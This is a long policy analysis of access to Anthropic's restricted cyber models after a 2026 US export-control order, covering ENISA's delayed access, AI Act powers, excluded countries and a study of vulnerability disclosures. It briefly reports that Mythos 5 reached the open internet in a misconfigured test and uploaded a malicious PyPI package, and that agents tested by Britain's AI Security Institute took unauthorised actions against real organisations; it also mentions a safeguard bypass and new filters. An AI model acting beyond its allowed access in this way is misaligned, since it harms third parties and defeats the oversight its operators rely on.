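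There is also some reason to suspect that the government treated Anthropic more harshly than other developers. It reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities, and Hegseth used the order to celebrate the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. While the order was in force, OpenAI had Trusted Access partnerships with several allied countries. But on 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. This makes it less likely that the government was only punishing Anthropic.

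Anthropic resolved the dispute partly by training a new filter that blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. According to the company, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Kessler had named CAISI as the part of the department that assesses such risks. If its testers found even the old safeguards that strong, the order looks harder to defend in hindsight.

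### What happened to foreign Glasswing members

The order named Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so Anthropic could apparently keep supplying the older Mythos Preview. Several companies told Bloomberg they still had it, according to heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*. American security firms kept Mythos Preview while the EU's cyber agency went without it, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, and it was unclear how Anthropic was deciding who got access.

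The order was about two new models, but it also held up foreigners who had expected a third, Mythos Preview. This is a guess, but Lutnick's wording may have made Anthropic cautious. He named the two new models in one place but referred in another to "the Mythos or Fable models", which a nervous lawyer could read as including Mythos Preview. With criminal penalties possible, Anthropic had little reason to test the narrower reading for a partner that had not yet begun work.

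Korean and Japanese members were still preparing to use the model, so they lost time but no work in progress. An interruption six months later could have been much worse, because engineers might have been halfway through checking hundreds of suspected flaws.

After 30 June foreign members no longer needed a licence, but most still seem to have lacked access to Mythos 5. Anthropic announced on 1 July that access to both models "is now restored", which was misleading for Mythos 5. The Associated Press reported, in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Administration Lifts Restrictions on Anthropic's Claude Models* (2026), that Anthropic was restoring that model only for vetted American organisations. In its longer announcement, Anthropic said it was still working with the government to extend access to other Glasswing partners, American and foreign, but gave no date.

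The order lasted 18 days, between 5% and 10% of the six to twelve months that Anthropic expected its lead to last. A partner that waited until September for Mythos 5, as ENISA did, lost nearly three months, between a quarter and half of the expected lead. The loss was somewhat smaller for anyone who could use Mythos Preview in the meantime.

In one respect, foreign partners were worse off after the order was withdrawn. While it was in force, Anthropic could apply for a licence through a government website and expect a decision. From July, a foreign cyber agency depended on talks between Anthropic and American officials, with no application process or published standard.

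### What the government can still do

Lutnick lifted the order on three conditions, according to a Reuters report carried by DW. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to both that report and *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026). Changed circumstances could mean almost anything, including a new bypass or US government concern about another foreign partner.

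Anthropic also promised the US government expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and computing power for joint research. Foreign partners were not party to this agreement, but their access depends on Anthropic keeping it. A Japanese bank could follow every security rule and still lose access to Mythos because Anthropic had failed to report something to the US government.

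The episode also made Trump's voluntary scheme for new models less voluntary in practice. When a congressman asked in July how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". After lifting the order, Lutnick wrote on social media that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to GovCon Wire's *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The June executive order does not require such approval, but few developers will want to risk releasing a model without it.

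Members of Congress asked for clearer rules. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The members asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same abilities and what would persuade him to restore access. Kessler later said he expected more rules on releasing advanced models, though he did not think more regulation necessarily meant more security.

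Anthropic has proposed a scale for judging how serious a bypass is, and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score four things: how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon method would score very low for what it adds to existing tools. A shared scale might have shortened the argument in June, but it would not bind the Commerce Department. The companies drafting it also have an interest in setting a high threshold for recalling their products.

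Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead identify the technical abilities that concern it and publish a control that applies to every developer. Even a strict published rule would be better for allies, because it could name exempt countries or set security conditions that a foreign agency could meet in advance.

Greenberg Traurig advises companies to find every tool that calls an advanced model, work out which foreign staff can reach it, and prepare to switch to another model. A foreign Glasswing member could take similar steps, and should keep its own complete record of each flaw so that its engineers can finish the repair without Mythos. Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, remained available throughout June as a fallback. But a second American supplier is no protection if the government restricts both. An agency can be sure of keeping access only to a model it has downloaded, and in July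 downloadable models were still months behind.

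## The European Union: from offer to working access

Anthropic offered Claude Mythos to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, at the end of May 2026, and on 10 September the European Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing it. In between, several news outlets reported that the agency already had access. ENISA, which is based in Greece, mostly helps others defend themselves by issuing guidance, maintaining services such as the EU's vulnerability database, and working with member states' cyber agencies and incident response teams.

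### Pressure from the European Parliament

No EU body was known to be in Project Glasswing in April, and it was not obvious which one should be. When OpenAI offered access to GPT-5.5 in May, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier could not yet say whether ENISA, the AI Office or the Commission's digital department would get it, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026). The AI Office, part of that department, enforces the EU's AI Act. ENISA was probably the easier choice for Anthropic, because it works on cyber defence and does not regulate the company.

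On 6 May the Parliament's internal market committee debated the dangers of Mythos. Anthropic declined to attend, citing short notice. The political groups Renew Europe and The Left said they regretted its absence, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. Lucilla Sioli, who heads the AI Office, told the committee that talks with Anthropic had not yet led to access.

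The same month, 30 members from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. They warned that the EU's cybersecurity rules were not ready for the new hacking tools and asked that ENISA get access, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Markéta Gregorová, a Czech Green, urged the EU in a plenary debate to use its market and regulatory power to obtain Mythos "at any cost and as quickly as possible", Agence Europe reported.

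Hans de Vries, ENISA's head of operations, was calmer. He told the committee that companies were already using less sophisticated models to fix their flaws. He expected a few painful years but not "doomsday", LaCasse reported. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member, blamed most of the risk on old software and wanted guidelines to help companies get rid of it. They had a point, since a hospital whose booking system no longer gets updates gains little from a longer list of the system's flaws.

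It is hard to tell whether the pressure led to the offer. Anthropic made it about three weeks after the hearing, but the company was then preparing to add about 150 organisations around the world, so ENISA might have been included anyway.

### An offer reported as access

Commission officials met Anthropic in San Francisco on 29 May, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. That weekend the company told the Commission that it would let ENISA join Glasswing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) made the news public on Monday 1 June, but said only that Anthropic was "set to give" ENISA the model.

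Other outlets went further. Techzine wrote that ENISA was becoming a member of the group, and The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos* reported the end of a standoff. SiliconANGLE, citing the Financial Times, listed ENISA among the bodies that got access in June. In July, Bertuzzi (2026) still wrote in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* that the agency had "gained restricted access".

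European officials were more careful. *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic over possible future access* (Foo, 2026) reported that Regnier welcomed progress on "potential future access" on 1 June. In *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, Pisonero Hernández cited an ENISA source who said that even this was not yet confirmed. Digital Watch reported that an ENISA official had confirmed the agency did not have active access. Bertuzzi's September story for Euronews was headlined *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). The June reports therefore described an offer, and ENISA got working access only in late summer.

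ENISA and Anthropic were due to meet on 18 June to continue the talks. They had arranged the meeting before the US export-control order of 12 June, which was still in force on 18 June, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud*.

On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. The agency still had no access to version 5.1, which Anthropic had released nine days earlier, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). Neither the Commission nor Anthropic said which configuration ENISA had, so it is unclear how many of the model's safeguards were switched on.

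### What the two sides had to settle

In June a source close to the talks told Pisonero Hernández that the priority was a framework "guaranteeing secure access to the model" on the European side. The EU still had to create this framework, which probably had to cover who could log in, how to stop the model from reaching systems outside the test, and where to keep the list of flaws it found.

These precautions were reasonable. In July, AI agents that Britain's AI Security Institute was testing took unauthorised action against real organisations. In September, the day before the Commission confirmed ENISA's access, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 had reached the open internet during a badly configured test and uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public site where programmers download Python code. If ENISA had rushed to connect the model to its ordinary network in June, it might have had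 a similar accident.

The EU also wanted to limit what Anthropic could see. The talks covered how much access the company would have to EU systems when European bodies used Mythos, according to a Financial Times report relayed in heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. Like the Japanese banks, ENISA has to send any code it wants the model to examine outside the agency. Under its October rules, Anthropic keeps participants' data by default to detect misuse.

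Anthropic is more willing to admit a foreign agency if it can monitor what the agency does, but an agency that Anthropic can monitor will hesitate to submit anything secret. The two sides could avoid this conflict by starting with open-source code or simulated networks, which contain no secrets. The terms between ENISA and Anthropic are not public, so it isn't known whether they did this.

Techzine reported that ENISA may use the model only for defence. This rule is simple for a bank, which can scan its own software, but less clear for ENISA, which has few systems of its own. Another body, CERT-EU, supports the security of the EU's institutions, and the member states have their own response teams. ENISA's position is closest to that of South Korea's KISA, because its access helps mainly if it can pass its findings to those who run the systems. In September the Commission mentioned only testing,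 so ENISA apparently had permission for defensive work but was still evaluating the model.

### Where the five months went

ENISA gained access 156 days after Anthropic announced Glasswing. The dates below are slightly approximate because Anthropic made its offer over a weekend and ENISA may have begun testing a few days before Regnier confirmed it.

| Period | Length | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|
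| 7 April to 31 May | 54 days | Anthropic had made no offer; from late April the White House opposed a larger Glasswing |
| 31 May to 12 June | 12 days | No agreed terms and no secure framework in the EU |
| 12 to 30 June | 18 days | US licence requirement; terms still open |
| 30 June to 10 September | 72 days | Anthropic at first restored Mythos 5 only to approved American organisations; terms apparently still under negotiation |

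Anthropic bears most of the responsibility for the first period, because it chose the members and the Commission was asking to join. But Anthropic was not entirely free to choose, since it told the Commission that Washington would have to agree. American law blocked access to Mythos 5 for 18 days, but ENISA might not have been ready to use the model then anyway.

The order did not name the older Mythos Preview. Either Anthropic read the order cautiously and withheld that model from ENISA, or the terms for ENISA's access were not ready.

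The 72 days after the order are the hardest to explain. Techzine, citing Bloomberg, reported months of wrangling over the nature and scope of ENISA's access. Anthropic was still discussing foreign partners with the US government in July. It is not publicly known when American officials agreed to ENISA's access, or whether their agreement was formally required.

ENISA's dealings with OpenAI give some idea of how ready the agency was. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had access within about a week. The comparison with Mythos 5 unfairly favours OpenAI, because Astra was released publicly while Mythos 5 was open only to approved partners. OpenAI and ENISA had also been partners since June, so they had presumably settled most of the terms before Astra came out.

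GPT-5.6-Cyber is a fairer comparison, because OpenAI restricted that model too. ENISA received it before receiving Mythos 5, according to Newman (2026), in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*, so by early September at the latest the agency could meet one American developer's conditions for a permissive cyber model. Unless Anthropic demanded much more than OpenAI did, a lack of European preparation was probably not the main obstacle by the end of the summer. The remaining possibilities are Washington's consent and the dispute over terms, and the evidence does not show which mattered more.

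The delay was serious by ENISA's own estimate. In its July guidance, ENISA (2026) expected models that anyone can download to reach a similar level within 9 to 12 months. The agency spent more than three months of that time waiting to use a model it had already been offered.

### What the AI Act allows

From 2 August the Commission could also use the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 55 covers companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", which includes the risk that someone will use a model for large-scale cyberattacks. These companies must test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Regulators' power to examine models comes from Article 92, not from Article 55 as The Next Web reported.

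*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains how the office's powers build on one another. Article 91 lets the AI Office demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough, or if the office's panel of scientists warns of a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. The developer must then provide access, which can extend to the source code. Under Article 93, the office can require the developer to reduce a risk or, in an extreme case, withdraw the model from the EU market. The Commission can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

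Article 92 allows evaluations for two purposes: to check whether a developer is complying with the law, and to investigate systemic risks. Suppose the AI Office used it to examine Mythos and found that the model could take over a simulated hospital network. The office could require Anthropic to strengthen its filters. But the article would not let the office lend the model to a real hospital in Lyon, or give it to ENISA to scan the hospital's software. The hospital would still need the model after the office had assessed the risk and no longer needed it, because the hospital's software keeps changing.

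The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the same distinction. A note in the plan explains that testing whether a model suits a security task is different from evaluating it under the AI Act, and takes different skills and resources.

Even the power to inspect Mythos was uncertain. Technology companies dispute whether the rules apply before a model reaches the market, according to Bertuzzi, and Anthropic had never put Mythos on general sale. The Commission had a reasonable answer, because Fable 5, which has been on general sale again since July, is the same underlying model with stronger filters. But the Commission's most severe penalty, banning a model from Europe, would not have helped a European agency that wanted to use it. If Washington's order had still been in force in August, Anthropic might have had to choose between a European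 fine and American criminal penalties.

Regulatory power may also make developers warier. Bertuzzi reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have preferred evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute because it has no power to regulate them. But the approaching deadline gave Anthropic a reason to reach an agreement. Regnier had said in May that the Commission would ensure it got access, if necessary, once its powers began. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 less than six weeks after those powers took effect. The Commission has not said whether the law was decisive, and there is no public sign that it sent Anthropic a formal request.

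### Few people for a large task

In June Virkkunen told the Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The Next Web, which may have counted a slightly different group, put the team at 36 when enforcement began in August. By either count, about 40 people have to oversee the most advanced models on the European market.

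The AI Office probably has too few staff. Officials there thought in April that it lacked both the staff and the authority to respond to a major crisis, according to a Politico report cited by LaCasse. A study by the organisation Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, about four times the present number. Recruitment was already difficult before Mythos, as Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported.

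ENISA is also short of capacity, although more regulators would not have got it the model any sooner. In July it warned that it, software makers and the national response teams might need reinforcement to handle a large wave of newly discovered flaws. One organisation told ENISA that it had registered about 80 flaws in the first quarter of 2025 and nearly 500 in the first quarter of 2026. When it began using advanced AI tools, the number jumped to about 500 a day.

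ENISA also described an "authority gap" in the organisations that must install the patches. Attackers may need only minutes to use a flaw, but the committees that approve changes to important systems cannot decide that fast. Organisations could let software install patches without waiting for approval, but this risks breaking the service. Large organisations will probably manage this sooner than small ones, which have less money and fewer skilled staff.

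### The Action Plan of 7 July

The Commission presented its Action Plan a week after Washington lifted the export-control order. The plan has no legal force, and Virkkunen said no new legislation would accompany it, according to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*. Four of the plan's measures concern access to models or testing them.

| Measure | Due | Who is responsible | What it would provide |
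|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint for structured access | Last quarter of 2026 | Commission and ENISA | Published criteria for giving European organisations access |
| Secure testing platform | Last quarter of 2026 | ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service | A controlled place to try models on security work |
| Evaluation capacity | 2027 | Commission, through a call for proposals | Independent European tests of models' risks |
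| Joint procurement | No date | Commission and member states | Possibly, shared purchase of access |

The blueprint responds to the complaint that foreign companies decide who gets access without explaining how. It is to set security conditions, as well as criteria for different types of organisation, such as national authorities, infrastructure operators and security firms. The Commission also wants developers to give early notice of new programmes and wants organisations with access to share what they learn.

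A Spanish water company could therefore find out in advance what it had to prove. But the blueprint will not bind developers, so Anthropic could still refuse a company that met every criterion. Developers might adopt the blueprint if it saved them from assessing each European applicant from scratch.

They would have less reason to do so if the European criteria differed from the American ones. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy (2026) warns that developers could then face several inconsistent procedures, which would slow defenders' access. The Commission cannot easily avoid such differences, because the White House has not published its framework for new models. The G7 countries discussed a common scheme for "trusted partners" at their June summit in France, but had announced no concrete progress by July.

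#### If a model is withdrawn

The blueprint is also meant to include contingency measures in case a developer or a foreign government restricts or withdraws access. The Commission has not yet said what these would be. Such measures could not have restored access to Mythos 5 on 12 June, but they might have specified which model agencies should use instead and who would finish checking the flaws already found. The plan encourages organisations to use models already available, especially open-source ones, which a foreign government cannot switch off once an organisation has downloaded them.

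The Commission's longer-term answer is to build advanced models in Europe. It concedes that this would take hundreds of billions of euros and that public money could cover only part of it, so it wants to attract large amounts of private investment. Its current research funding for AI and cybersecurity is €200 million. The Commission admits that Europe will depend on "AI systems made elsewhere that others can suddenly switch off" until it has its own models.

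The Commission will only "explore" joint procurement with the member states. Joint procurement might help small countries pay for access, and a group of governments could bargain for better terms on data storage. But it would not have solved ENISA's problem, which was getting permission to use Mythos at all.

#### A place to test

The testing platform more directly addresses the secure environment that ENISA and Anthropic discussed in June. Participants will be able to try models on tasks such as finding and repairing flaws and responding to attacks, without touching real infrastructure. The Commission plans to expand existing cyber ranges before building new ones, and an existing Joint Research Centre platform could be the starting point. ENISA will control access and combine the results.

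Participants must bring their own model access keys and tools, and pay their own costs. For example, a Belgian electricity company that wanted to try Mythos on a simulated grid would need Anthropic's approval and the money to run the tests. The platform would protect the company's real grid and might make its application to Anthropic more convincing, but it would not help a hospital without a key or a budget. ENISA's July guidance notes that small and medium-sized firms may need extra support to get the latest models, but the platform's rules do not provide any.

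The separate evaluation capacity is meant to test models for systemic risks and give the AI Office a European alternative to foreign evaluators. It will not certify that a model complies with the AI Act.

#### Dates and delivery

Accounts of the deadlines differ slightly. In the plan, the European Commission promises to support "the establishment" of the evaluation capacity in 2027. Its press release, *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is more ambitious and gives 2027 as the year the capacity is expected to be operational. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy also gives 2027 as the date for the criteria for outside evaluators, but the plan sets no date for those. Techzine describes the testing platform as part of the blueprint, but in the plan they are separate measures with the same deadline.

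By early December the Commission did not appear to have published the blueprint, and there was no public sign that the testing platform had opened. Both were due by the end of the quarter, less than four weeks away. ENISA published guidance on AI-powered threats in July, as set out in the plan. But an internal draft existed on 4 May, two months before the Commission presented the plan, so the plan had little to do with producing the guidance.

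### The member states' own agencies

There is little public evidence about whether the national cyber agencies got access. Seven EU countries, including France and Germany, appeared on the press list of Glasswing members in June, but the member in each could have been a company. Bloomberg described ENISA as the first EU agency to get an offer, but this does not rule out earlier access for a national body. OpenAI did not name the agencies involved in its partnerships with EU countries.

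ENISA's guidance quotes earlier warnings about advanced AI from the Belgian, Dutch and Irish cyber agencies. The Dutch agency saw a structural change in the pace of attack and defence, and the Irish agency told organisations to review their equipment and patching. The agencies could have given this advice without using Mythos, so the warnings do not show whether any of them had access to it.

ENISA's access does not automatically extend to national agencies. Under the NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law, member states supervise their own infrastructure operators, and national teams respond to attacks. The Commission lists member states' authorities as a separate group of applicants in its plans for the blueprint. Some national politicians would probably object to ENISA acting for all member states. In a French Senate document that mentions Mythos, senators complained that a proposal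 would strengthen ENISA at the expense of the national agencies.

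## Those left out and what exclusion cost them

Anthropic's terms bar companies in China and Russia, and companies they own elsewhere, from using any Claude model. Most other countries face no such ban, but many received no known offer to join Project Glasswing, and some lack the staff, secure facilities and money to use Claude Mythos even if invited. The best evidence of what those left out missed is a November 2026 study by Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London, which compared the first Glasswing firms with Chinese and Russian companies that could not join. Mosk counted the flaws that software firms publish, so the results are a poor guide to the security of a whole country.

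### Companies that Anthropic bars

The ban predates Mythos. Anthropic does not offer its services in China or Russia, but Chinese companies kept getting access through subsidiaries in other countries. A growing number of these subsidiaries were in Singapore, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

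On 4 September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban on unsupported regions to any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from those regions, wherever it operates, according to its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). If a Beijing company owns 60% of a holding company that owns all of a Singapore software firm, the Singapore firm cannot use Claude. No American AI company had limited sales to China before, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025), and an executive acknowledged that the rule would affect Anthropic's revenue.

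The rule depends on who owns a company, not on its employees' nationality. A Chinese engineer at a German bank may use Claude, whereas the US export-control order of June 2026 would have stopped her from using Mythos 5. Ownership is also a crude test of Chinese influence. SK Telecom, whose parent group is Korean, apparently passed that test, but the White House later had Anthropic remove it from Glasswing.

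### Countries without an offer

Press reports of the June expansion named fourteen countries with new members, and ComplexDiscovery lists the same fourteen. None is in Africa, Latin America, the Middle East or South-East Asia. The list is incomplete, so an organisation in one of those regions may have had an offer. Officials there seem to have said little in public about being left out. Australia and Britain, which had to wait despite being wealthy and on good terms with Anthropic, have made clearer statements.

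On 22 April a spokesperson for Australia's central bank said it was closely monitoring Mythos and was in contact with other agencies and the firms it regulates, according to Central Banking's *RBA ‘closely monitoring’ Mythos amid cyber security concerns*. Australia's government signed an agreement with Anthropic that month, but nobody in the country was known to have the model. The central bank could not use Mythos to check payment companies' systems, though it could warn them about the model.

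At the end of May Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said that British banks had not yet arranged access to the model, according to GARP (2026), an association of risk managers. Britain's AI Security Institute had been testing it since April, but the institute's access left British banks no better placed than Australian banks.

Even if poorer countries were offered access to Mythos, it might achieve little. Renzullo and Hall's report on cybersecurity policy in Latin America is not about Mythos, but it names Bolivia, El Salvador, Guatemala and Honduras as still developing basic cyber capabilities. A small ministry might not meet Anthropic's security requirements, and it would also need people to act on the findings. Jamie Dimon, who runs JPMorganChase, one of the launch partners, said he thought the bank had "hundreds of people doing it full time now", according to SoftwareSeni's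 *Inside Project Glasswing and the Geopolitical Fight Over Mythos 5 Access*.

Since October, security teams in any country Anthropic serves have been able to apply without waiting for an offer, and OpenAI began taking applications in February. The main obstacle for a country like Honduras is now probably a lack of resources. OpenAI's subsidies, which started with American defenders, might eventually help.

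### What early access changed for software firms

Mosk combined the international register of publicly disclosed flaws with China's national database, for a total of 177,104 flaws published between January 2024 and October 2026. Each entry in the register gives a publication date and the affected products, and many name the person who found the flaw. Catalogues kept by CISA and the security firm VulnCheck list flaws that attackers have used.

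The firms with access were Glasswing's twelve launch partners, including Anthropic, and IBM, which joined in May. Mosk compared them mainly with 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to small router makers, over the six months before and the six months after the launch. Another comparison added nine Russian firms, but these published only ten flaws in that period, so the study contains almost no evidence about Russia. A third used 26 large companies, such as Oracle, Intel and SAP, that were from other countries and were not launch partners.

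In each comparison, Mosk estimated how much faster disclosures grew at the Glasswing firms than at the others. A constant difference between the groups, such as Microsoft's much larger number of products, therefore does not distort the result.

| Outcome for Glasswing firms | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | Chinese firms | About 120% more, or 36 more per firm each month |
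| Flaws disclosed, to May only | 26 large non-Chinese firms | About 40% more |
| High-impact flaws disclosed | Chinese firms | About 150% more |
| Share of flaws exploited within a month | Chinese firms | Down 0.9 percentage points from 1.4% |
| Number of flaws exploited within three months | 26 large non-Chinese firms | No clear change |

The firms' own security teams published about four of the flaws they found per firm each month before they had access to Mythos, and 32 afterwards. Reports from outsiders, who did not have the model, only tripled, which is good evidence that the model itself caused much of the firms' increase. High-impact flaws (those that could do more damage than the median flaw) rose the most.

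The effect of Mythos alone was probably smaller than 120%, because the Chinese firms lacked Anthropic's ordinary models too. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and when Mosk allowed for a separate increase from that month, the increase after the Mythos launch was about 63%. This figure may be too low, because partners were already using Mythos in March.

The 40% estimate may also be too low. It covers only April and May, before disclosures reached their peak. The comparison group also includes a Glasswing member, Cloudflare, which had found 2,000 bugs by May. Cloudflare publishes only about one flaw a month, so it hardly affects the average, but other companies in the group may have been among the 40 or more unnamed organisations that Anthropic admitted in April.

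A Brazilian or Kenyan software company could use Opus or GPT-5.5 while it waited for Mythos, so the 40% and 63% estimates are a better guide to what it missed than the comparison with China.

#### Repairs and outside researchers

Vendors did not become slower at fixing flaws. Mosk ruled out a slowdown of more than about 13%, using reports from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes outside researchers' discoveries to vendors. The volunteers and companies that package Linux for users also kept up, taking a median of one day to ship a fix.

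These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's count, in which only about one in eight flaws reported to open-source projects had a known patch by November. But Mosk could only observe disclosed flaws, which were usually published together with a fix. The Glasswing firms together published roughly 470 extra flaws a month, whereas Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones by late May. Any backlog of unpatched flaws is probably among those not yet published.

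Outside researchers, many of whom earn a fee for each flaw they report, moved from Glasswing firms' code to other companies' code. Mosk followed 7,237 of them. A researcher who had worked only on Glasswing firms' products reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in the products of other non-Chinese vendors. These researchers were no more likely to stop work altogether. But the change per person was small. Even those who had done most of their work on Glasswing code reported only about one fewer flaw there every two years, and part of the decline may have begun before the launch.

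Companies without access to the Mythos model still benefited modestly, because some of the people who used to search Microsoft's or Google's code were now searching theirs.

#### The share of flaws that attackers used

The fall in the share of exploited flaws does not show that attacks fell, because the share also falls when firms disclose more flaws. Suppose that a group of firms discloses 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14 of them within a month, or 1.4%. With Mythos, the firms disclose 2,200 flaws, an increase of 120%. The extra 1,200 are old mistakes that no attacker had noticed, so attackers still exploit 14, and the share drops by nearly 0.8 percentage points to about 0.6%.

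Dilution of this kind could therefore account for most of the 0.9-point fall, and Mosk explains it the same way. The share also fell over three months, but by less relative to Chinese firms, and that fall could be due to chance. Mosk calls the evidence of a decline suggestive because only thirteen firms had access.

The search may still have helped, even though the number did not change. If a firm repairs a flaw in May, an attacker cannot discover it in December. Mosk expects any such benefit to appear late, because attackers had largely prepared the zero-day attacks of April to September before Glasswing began. Attackers also exploited only about 6.5 of the Glasswing firms' flaws a month within three months of disclosure. With so few cases, Mosk could rule out a doubling but not a moderate rise or fall.

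Publishing so many more flaws did not lead to a detectable surge in attacks. A surge was a reasonable fear, because attackers also learn where to look from every published flaw.

### From software firms to countries

One weakness of Mosk's comparison is that Anthropic chose the members and picked large firms whose software is widely used. These firms might have found more flaws than small Chinese router makers in 2026 even without Mythos. The two groups' disclosures had not diverged noticeably in the months before members got access, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

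Chinese firms also follow different disclosure rules. Since 2021 they have had to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days, and the rules restrict sharing details abroad. If Beijing had tightened these rules in April, the Glasswing firms would have looked better by comparison for reasons unrelated to AI. Mosk found no sign of this, as Chinese disclosures rose from 157 per month before the launch to 193 per month after it. But flaws that the authorities kept entirely secret would not appear in any public database.

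The most serious gap for a government is that Mosk could see when a vendor released a patch but not whether anyone installed it. Hospitals in Lima and Ohio that both run Windows can get the same patch on the same day, so Peru benefited from Microsoft's access without belonging to Glasswing. The Ohio hospital gained nothing if it didn't install the patch.

The reverse is true of Chinese products. Huawei, Lenovo and TP-Link sell their equipment worldwide, so when these companies find fewer flaws, their foreign customers bear part of the risk. According to Mosk, the flaws that attackers exploit in Chinese products are mostly in routers and cameras, which they gather into large networks of infected devices. They can use these networks against anybody, including companies in countries with full access to Mythos.

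To measure how much exclusion harms a country, a researcher would need to know how often attackers broke into its hospitals, banks and ministries before and after some of those organisations got the model. Public registers rarely list flaws in the organisations' own software and settings, so Mosk's data could not show them.

### How far substitutes help

#### Patches

For shared software, a free patch is nearly as good as membership if the user installs it before attackers work out the flaw from it. Firefox's developers publish corrected code before the finished update reaches users, so in the interval even careful users have nothing to install. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October experiment in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from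 the victim.

For software and settings that nobody else shares, a country still needs a model it can run itself.

#### Public models

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares several models that a country without Mythos could use. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs website code, with their patches, and scores how far the model gets towards a full attack. CTF-Archive contains 285 difficult hacking puzzles.

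| Model | Availability | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Approved organisations | 57.2 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Public, with filters | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Public, with filters | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Anyone can download it | 21.4 | 39.3 |

Mythos Preview was clearly the best at building exploits, but GPT-5.5 did slightly better on the puzzles, so in some kinds of work an organisation without Mythos was at less of a disadvantage than the ExploitBench scores suggest. But CAISI ran the American models with their outer filters switched off, so an ordinary customer would get less help from GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8 than CAISI did.

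ExploitBench is also a better measure of danger than of defensive value, because it starts with a known, patched flaw, while defenders mainly want to find and repair unknown ones. An exploit helps prove that a flaw is serious, but a good engineer can often fix the flaw without one.

#### Downloadable models

Chinese developers make the strongest downloadable models. Estimates of how far these lag behind closed American models in cyber tasks are fairly consistent:

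- Lyptus Research estimated 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.
- In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months. GLM-5.2 matched a model released four months earlier on short tasks, but only one released nearly seven months earlier on long simulated attacks.
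- On 16 October Epoch AI estimated six to seven months for GLM-5.3.

GLM-5.3 came out in August, so by Epoch AI's estimate it was presumably about as capable as the best closed models released in early 2026, before Mythos Preview. AISI warned that no one could predict from its figure whether downloadable models would soon repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made.

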